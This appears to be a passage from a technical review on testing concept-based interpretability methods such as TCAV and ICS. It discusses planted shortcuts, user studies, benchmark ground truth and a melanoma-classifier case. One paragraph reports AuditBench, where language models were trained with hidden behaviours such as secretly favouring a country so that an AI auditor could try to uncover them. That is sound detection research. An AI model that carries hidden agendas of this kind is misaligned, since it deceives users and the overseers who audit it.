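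A program can also rank the concepts it finds. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split a layer's activations into a small set of recurring patterns and then examined the model's mistakes. Suppose a model recognises waterbirds partly by the sea behind them. It will miss some waterbirds on land and mistake some landbirds at sea for waterbirds. For each mistake, they moved the activations a step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely and recorded which concepts appeared or disappeared. A concept's bias score for class $y$ is

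$$S=\tfrac12\big(E_{\mathrm{FN}}+E_{\mathrm{FP}}\big),$$

where $E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the net share of missed examples of $y$ in which the step adds the concept, and $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the net share of examples wrongly assigned to $y$ in which the step removes it. If the step adds "sea" to 35 of 50 missed waterbirds and removes it from 24 of 40 false ones, the score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2, or 0.65.

Vitry and colleagues knew the planted shortcuts but did not use them to rank the concepts. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, concepts with scores above 0.55 consistently represented the background. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The method also recovered colour in a dataset of coloured digits.

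It did less well on CelebA, where networks had learned to associate blond hair with women. The highest-ranked concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that no small patch of a face is enough to show gender.

False alarms are also possible. In networks trained on digits without a colour shortcut, no concept scored above 0.7, but the threshold for suspicion was 0.55, so some concepts may have scored between the two and been wrongly flagged. A more basic limitation is that the method depends on the network's mistakes. If every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, in both the training images and the hospital's test images, a network that relies on the tag may make hardly any mistakes.

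Two other methods from 2026 rely on people or labels for part of the problem. *S²COPE* (2026) generates concepts in words. For a collection of skin photographs in which coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the patches. But the researchers used labels for the patches to decide which concepts to filter on. The resulting filter found images with patches with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. After retraining on the filtered data, an added patch caused the model to misclassify 59.9% of malignant lesions, down from 74.9%.

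In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trace how concepts in a vision transformer influence one another and use these connections to look for shortcuts without human labels. As a check, they disabled the ten concepts most strongly connected to each of 50 classes. The accuracy of one model, CLIP, fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the concepts matter to the predictions, but it can't show which of them are shortcuts, because disabling legitimate concepts can also lower accuracy.

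None of these experiments gave the discovered concepts to people who did not know about the shortcut. Research on language models has come closer to this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country, and had an AI agent investigate them without knowing what to look for. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the models. Features from sparse autoencoders, which, like the discovered concepts, nobody has to specify in advance, gave it little additional help. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised its success rate to 58%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even tools that reveal relevant evidence may not help, because the agent may overlook the evidence among the noise or fail to form a hypothesis from it.

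People can also see an irrelevant concept without recognising it as a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Five images with the same background as the original suggested that the AI was using the background. An introductory video had warned participants that overly similar images raise doubts about how well an AI will handle new situations.

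They nevertheless rated the AI at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not significant. Forty of the 59 were roughly indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same and only five preferred it to vary. A hospital tag is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a stretch of railway, so people might do better with tags. But the result suggests that automatic discovery would solve only part of the problem.

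### Predicting what a model will do

Another kind of user study measures whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Schrouff and colleagues tested their ICS method this way with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. The participants saw 40 images and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". All received basic information about the model, including its accuracy and some training images.

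| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Class-level scores | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Class-level and image-level scores | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Class-level scores did not help and may have been slightly harmful, while adding scores for each image clearly improved both accuracy and agreement.

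The class-level scores may still have been accurate. They measure how much stripes matter to the zebra class in general, so they are the same for all 40 images. Even perfectly accurate scores could be of little use for predicting which images the model will call zebras. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured image-level explanations and that many of the images were unusual cases.

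Nor does the improvement to 82% prove that the image-level scores were right about the concepts. ICS is based on the predicted probability, so its scores can reveal the prediction itself. This is easiest to see from the squared-cosine rule for two-class networks described earlier, which in full is

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C=\cos^2\theta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is again the angle between the CAV and the output weights, and $p$ is the predicted probability. The squared cosine can't be negative, so the sign of every score depends only on whether $p$ is above one half. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.5, the score is 0.10 when $p$ is 0.9 and −0.10 when $p$ is 0.1. A user could read the prediction from any concept's score, even if the CAV were a random direction labelled "stripes".

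The zebra classifier has 1,000 classes, so this formula does not apply to it exactly. But if the zebra probability stays close to zero all the way from the baseline to the image, its gradient and all the concept scores will be close to zero too. One image in the study showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey. The model did not label it a zebra, and all its concept scores were zero. A participant who noticed such a pattern could have done well without considering what the concepts meant. Some participants wondered whether scores of zero were a sign that the model would not predict "zebra".

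Usefulness and correctness therefore need separate tests. To check whether ICS is correct, one could edit the stripes out of a zebra photograph and see whether the output changes as much as the score implies. To check whether the concepts made the scores useful, one could repeat the study with the concept names shuffled. If people still predicted the model's output 82% of the time, the names would not have helped them.

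The explanations also helped least on the 11 images that the model got wrong, where a user would need them most. On these, image-level scores raised participants' accuracy only from 68% to 74%, not a significant improvement.

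## How far success on a planted test supports trust in other models

Suppose TCAV indicates that a network relies on captions planted in its training images, and a hospital wants to use TCAV to check whether its own network relies on text tags in X-rays. The caption test is a reason to trust TCAV's result for the hospital only if the network in that test really relied on the captions, the tags resemble the captions in whatever ways affect TCAV, and the hospital runs TCAV as the experimenters did.

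### Whether the known answer is right

Some benchmarks take the right answer from the data. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, test methods that extract concepts from networks trained on time series. They acknowledge that nobody has direct ground truth for what such a network relies on, so they assume that it relies on the patterns they built into the data. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) counts a pixel as important if it has a statistical relationship with the label. But a network may not use every pixel that could help it. If two pixels always have the same value, the network can ignore one of them, and a method that correctly gave that pixel no importance would score lower. In the Visual-TCAV experiment, for example, the networks barely used the Z tag, even though it always coincided with "zebra".

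Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish what is true of the data from what is true of the model, and measure the latter. They change one part of an input and take the resulting change in the model's output as that part's importance. This works even for a poor model because it measures what the model uses, regardless of whether the model should use it.

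A measured answer still depends on how the experimenter changes the input. In one test, each feature has about 100 possible levels, and the experimenters lower it by a single level. The effect of such a small change is almost the same as the gradient, so it is unsurprising that the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 while the runner-up scored 0.78. Integrated gradients scored only 0.64, but it measures the effect of a different change, from a baseline of zero to the actual input.

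Rane and colleagues' simulation has a similar problem. It has 100 concepts, 15 of which affect the images. They define a concept's true importance at a layer as the share of the variation in the activations that comes from changing the concept. By this definition, a concept that the layer encodes is important even if it has no effect on the output, and 13 of the 15 concepts have no bearing on the correct label. TCAV could therefore be scored as wrong for correctly finding that those 13 don't affect the output. Their own method, ICON, had the lowest error in the hidden layers, but this is evidence more about what the layers encode than about what the model relies on. At the output, ICON was no better than a standard regression measure (errors of 0.15 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1).

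They measured reliance on the planted microscope lens as the difference in a classifier's balanced accuracy between test images with the lens and the same images without it. This difference rose from 0.2 points when 10% of melanoma images had the lens to 7.0 points when 90% did. But balanced accuracy is an average over nine diagnoses, and only melanoma images had the lens, so the difference could be at most 1.1 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Part of the rise therefore comes from more test images having the lens. Adding the lens to the same images for every classifier and counting the changed predictions would avoid this.

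The only way to be certain of the answer is to write the model by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this with small neural networks whose weights they choose. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula that outputs the proportion of an object's pixels that are visible. The formula has no layers, so *ShapBPT* can't use it to test methods like Grad-CAM, and it wouldn't work for testing TCAV either.

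Hand-built networks may also behave differently from trained ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, some features cancel the effect of others. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.061 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-picked weights push gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. But they graded the trained networks against the hand-built networks' answers, which assumes that those answers are also correct for the trained networks.

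For a trained network, the best option is therefore to measure the effect of an intervention, provided that the intervention and the method under test measure the same quantity.

### Whether the planted signal resembles the real concept

Captions and tags are easy cases because they have sharp edges, take up a small area and usually predict the label strongly. Adebayo and colleagues planted a background blur, which predicted the label but was neither sharp-edged nor small, and TCAV missed it.

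Natural concepts also come with typical surroundings. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that CAV classifiers wrongly accepted as examples of a concept. The mistakes suggest that the classifier for buildings responds to sky and the one for cars responds to roads. A tag pasted onto random X-rays has no typical surroundings, so a test with tags can't reveal this error.

Correlated concepts cause a related problem. Most of the concepts in Rane and colleagues' simulation have no effect on the images, so their true importance is zero by any definition. When the correlation between such a concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, its measured importance increased by a factor of 8 to 12 with a linear classifier and at most 1.2 with ICON. Tests such as BAM, in which the concepts are uncorrelated, can't reveal this problem.

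Even a nearly perfect result may not carry over to another type of data. The plain gradient scored 0.98 on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' table of three features but 0.38 on their bird silhouettes. It was also exactly at chance on a second measure, which tests whether a method can tell important regions of the silhouette from random ones.

Making a test gradually harder until the method fails would be more informative. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of robots with nine body parts and a known rule that determines each robot's type. They can make a part rare, lower the resolution until the knees are no longer visible, or leave one of ten foot shapes out of the training set. They built the robots to test concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then use them to predict the label. The same pictures could show how faint or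 rare a concept has to be before TCAV misses it. Researchers would still have to measure what each network uses, because the rule describes the data and a network may not have learned it.

### Whether the user runs the same method

TCAV can be run in many ways, and passing a published test supports only the version tested. The choice of layer can change the result. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether stripes matter to the tiger and leopard classes in a ResNet-50. The TCAV results showed a positive effect at a late layer but none at earlier layers, although the CAVs were over 96% accurate at all of these layers.

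The number of example images also affects how far a result carries over. *Probing the Probes* compared classifier CAVs with pattern-CAVs for 148 concepts. With 10 examples, the two kinds were almost identical on average, but with 50 they differed. The evidence that pattern-CAVs are more accurate comes from datasets with hundreds of images per class, so it may be of little use to someone with only 10 images.

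Wenkmann and Garreau warn that two people who use different random comparison images may draw different conclusions from the same model. Pfau and colleagues' shark experiment showed that the significance test can matter just as much.

Results may also depend on how many concepts the user tests. As Rane and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 100, ICON's error stayed at about 0.20 in the layer before the output, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. The researchers rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1, which favours ICON somewhat because many small false scores then add up to a large error. But a user who reads each score separately has a similar problem, since every extra concept adds another chance of a false positive.

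### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues give a good example of how to check CAVs on a realistic model. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in skin photographs, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. They then tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and rulers). The concepts came from Yan and colleagues (2023), who had used CAVs in only one layer. Nicolson and colleagues used several layers, with 70 images per concept and 30 CAVs for each.

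Irregular and atypical features had high TCAV scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores were consistent across layers. The scores for the shortcuts were often not significant. Someone who looked only at these scores could easily conclude that the network relies on the features a dermatologist would use, not on the shortcuts.

However, the CAVs for the clinical concepts were poor. With random comparison images, their accuracy was 50% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Nicolson and colleagues used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. The CAVs for the shortcuts reached 80% to 90%, which fits the suspicion that simple visual signals are easy tests. The TCAV scores were much the same with either comparison set, so a user could not have told from them that the clinical CAVs were poor.

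The more accurate clinical CAVs had another problem. The CAV for regular vascular structures was more similar to the CAV for irregular ones (cosine similarity 0.11) than to the CAV for any other concept (zero or less), although one would expect CAVs for opposite concepts to point in different directions. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues think it arose because the two concepts shared a comparison set, and they conclude that the TCAV scores for the clinical concepts can't be interpreted.

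A similarity of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the two CAVs are far from identical. They may share a component for visible blood vessels, which distinguishes both concepts from images without vessels. Using irregular structures as the comparison set for regular ones would remove that shared component.

For the shortcuts, Nicolson and colleagues mapped which parts of the image each CAV depended on. In early layers, the CAV for dark corners depended on the corners, as it should, but the one for dark borders depended mainly on the top edge. Suspecting that the example images were unbalanced, they flipped them at random. This made the CAVs more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers, but the results were still inconclusive. Rulers had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in a later one, although the CAVs from those two layers differed in accuracy by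 less than one percentage point. There was weak evidence of an effect for dark corners.

These checks can detect a bad CAV, but none of them measures the model's reliance on the concept, so they can't confirm that a score is right. Reliance on dark corners would be easy to measure by blacking out the corners of the test images and counting how many predictions change.

### What a perfect record shows

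Suppose a method has given the right answer in eight planted tests out of eight. If its true error rate is $e$ and the tests are independent, the probability of this is $(1-e)^8$. The largest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$e = 1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31.$$

The method could therefore be wrong almost a third of the time. It would have to pass 29 tests without an error to lower this upper limit to 10%, and 59 to lower it to 5%. Eight layers of one network don't count as eight independent tests, so the real limit is often higher. The calculation also applies only to further cases of the same kind as the tests, and a hospital's model may not be one.

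Most of the concepts a method reports can be wrong even if its error rate is low, when few of the tested concepts matter. In an invented example, a user tests 1,000 concepts, of which 100 matter to the model. The method flags 90% of those that matter and 20% of those that don't. It therefore reports 270 concepts, of which 180, or two-thirds, don't matter.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
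|---|---|---|---|
| Concept matters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Concept doesn't matter | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flags are right, or one in three. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the concepts matter, and the method flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If half of the concepts mattered, 82% of the same method's flags would be right. If all of them mattered, as in the FunnyBirds test of TCAV scores, every flag would be right. A user who tests a long list of concepts therefore can't assume the same share of correct flags as in a planted test. But about 99% of the unflagged concepts in the table don't matter, so in this example a negative result is much safer to trust than a positive one.

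*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common test for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia language models. The test accepts a feature as representing a word if the feature is active unusually often before that word. It rejected all 16 meaningless features that the researchers tried, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The researchers then removed real features that had passed. Removal worsened the model's prediction of the feature's word more than its prediction of other words for only 45% of the 405 features they could evaluate.

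By the formula, a method that never flags an irrelevant concept should be right every time it flags a concept, but the result was only 45%. The method may in fact flag some irrelevant concepts, since sixteen correct rejections are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 17%. The removal test may also have missed some real effects. The meaningless features were probably too easy to reject as well. A harder control would be a feature that is active before the right word but has no particular effect on predicting it. The test was still informative, since removal supported only 0.5% of comparison features that were about equally active.

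### Why easy tests are still useful

A method that can't find a large caption is unlikely to find a subtle change in tissue, so failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing one. As an invented example, suppose 95% of good methods and 60% of bad ones pass a caption test. If a method has a 50% chance of being good before the test, a pass raises that chance to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

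Easy tests can also find faults that realistic ones miss. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some features add the same amount to every class output and therefore can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features no importance, but the version in the Captum library had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

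A failure is informative only if the test is fair, however, and the restaurant-review benchmark was not entirely fair to TCAV.

### A test for one's own model

Users can make a planted test much more relevant by building it from their own model, data and suspected concept. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does something similar for methods that look for interactions between persona traits in language models' answers. It uses a plasmode, a dataset that keeps the structure of real data but contains an effect of known size. The researchers also run each method on data with no planted effect, so that every effect it reports is a false positive.

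A hospital that suspects its pneumonia model of relying on text tags could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what counts as reliance, for example an average change of at least 0.05 in the predicted probability when someone adds a tag. Choose the layers, example images, comparison images, score and significance test before looking at any results.
2. Make counterfactual pairs from X-rays that the model has not seen, by adding tags to some and covering the tags on others. Add a meaningless mark of the same size to a further set, to see how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.
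3. Train copies of the model on the hospital's own data with the tags removed, then with tags planted in, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of the pneumonia images. Train several copies at each level from different random starting points.
4. Measure how much each copy relies on the tags, using the method from step 2. The share of tagged images is not a substitute for this measurement.
5. Run TCAV on all the copies with the settings from step 1. Use test images in which tags and pneumonia occur together as often as they do in the hospital's archive, so that the copies trained without tags are a realistic test for false positives. Count the errors of both kinds.
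6. Run TCAV on the real model and compare its score with those of the copies.
7. Check any concept that TCAV flags with a different kind of test before acting on it.

The hospital could answer the question about tags without the copies by also applying step 2 to the real model. The copies are most useful for concepts that nobody can edit cleanly, such as a patient's age. For these concepts, the planted signal should be as faint and diffuse as the concept it represents, so a tag would be a poor choice.

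The main drawback is having to train many copies of the model. Even if TCAV gave no false positives on 29 copies trained without tags, its false-positive rate for tags could still be as high as 10%. The real model may also have learned something different from what the copies learned, even from the same data.

Step 7 is possible even without editing images. Rane and colleagues examined a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ICON indicated that it relied mainly on the participant's sex. When they retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller sample may account for some of the drop.

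They also tested a second network, which predicted people's age from brain scans. They checked whether its prediction still depended on a concept among people of the same age with the same values for seven other concepts. It did for three of the five concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, but for only one of the five that a linear classifier ranked highest. The effects were all tiny, with ICON giving each of its five concepts an importance of 0.4% or less, compared with about 77% for age. The linear classifier gave employment status a score of 0.36, but they found no significant dependence on it.
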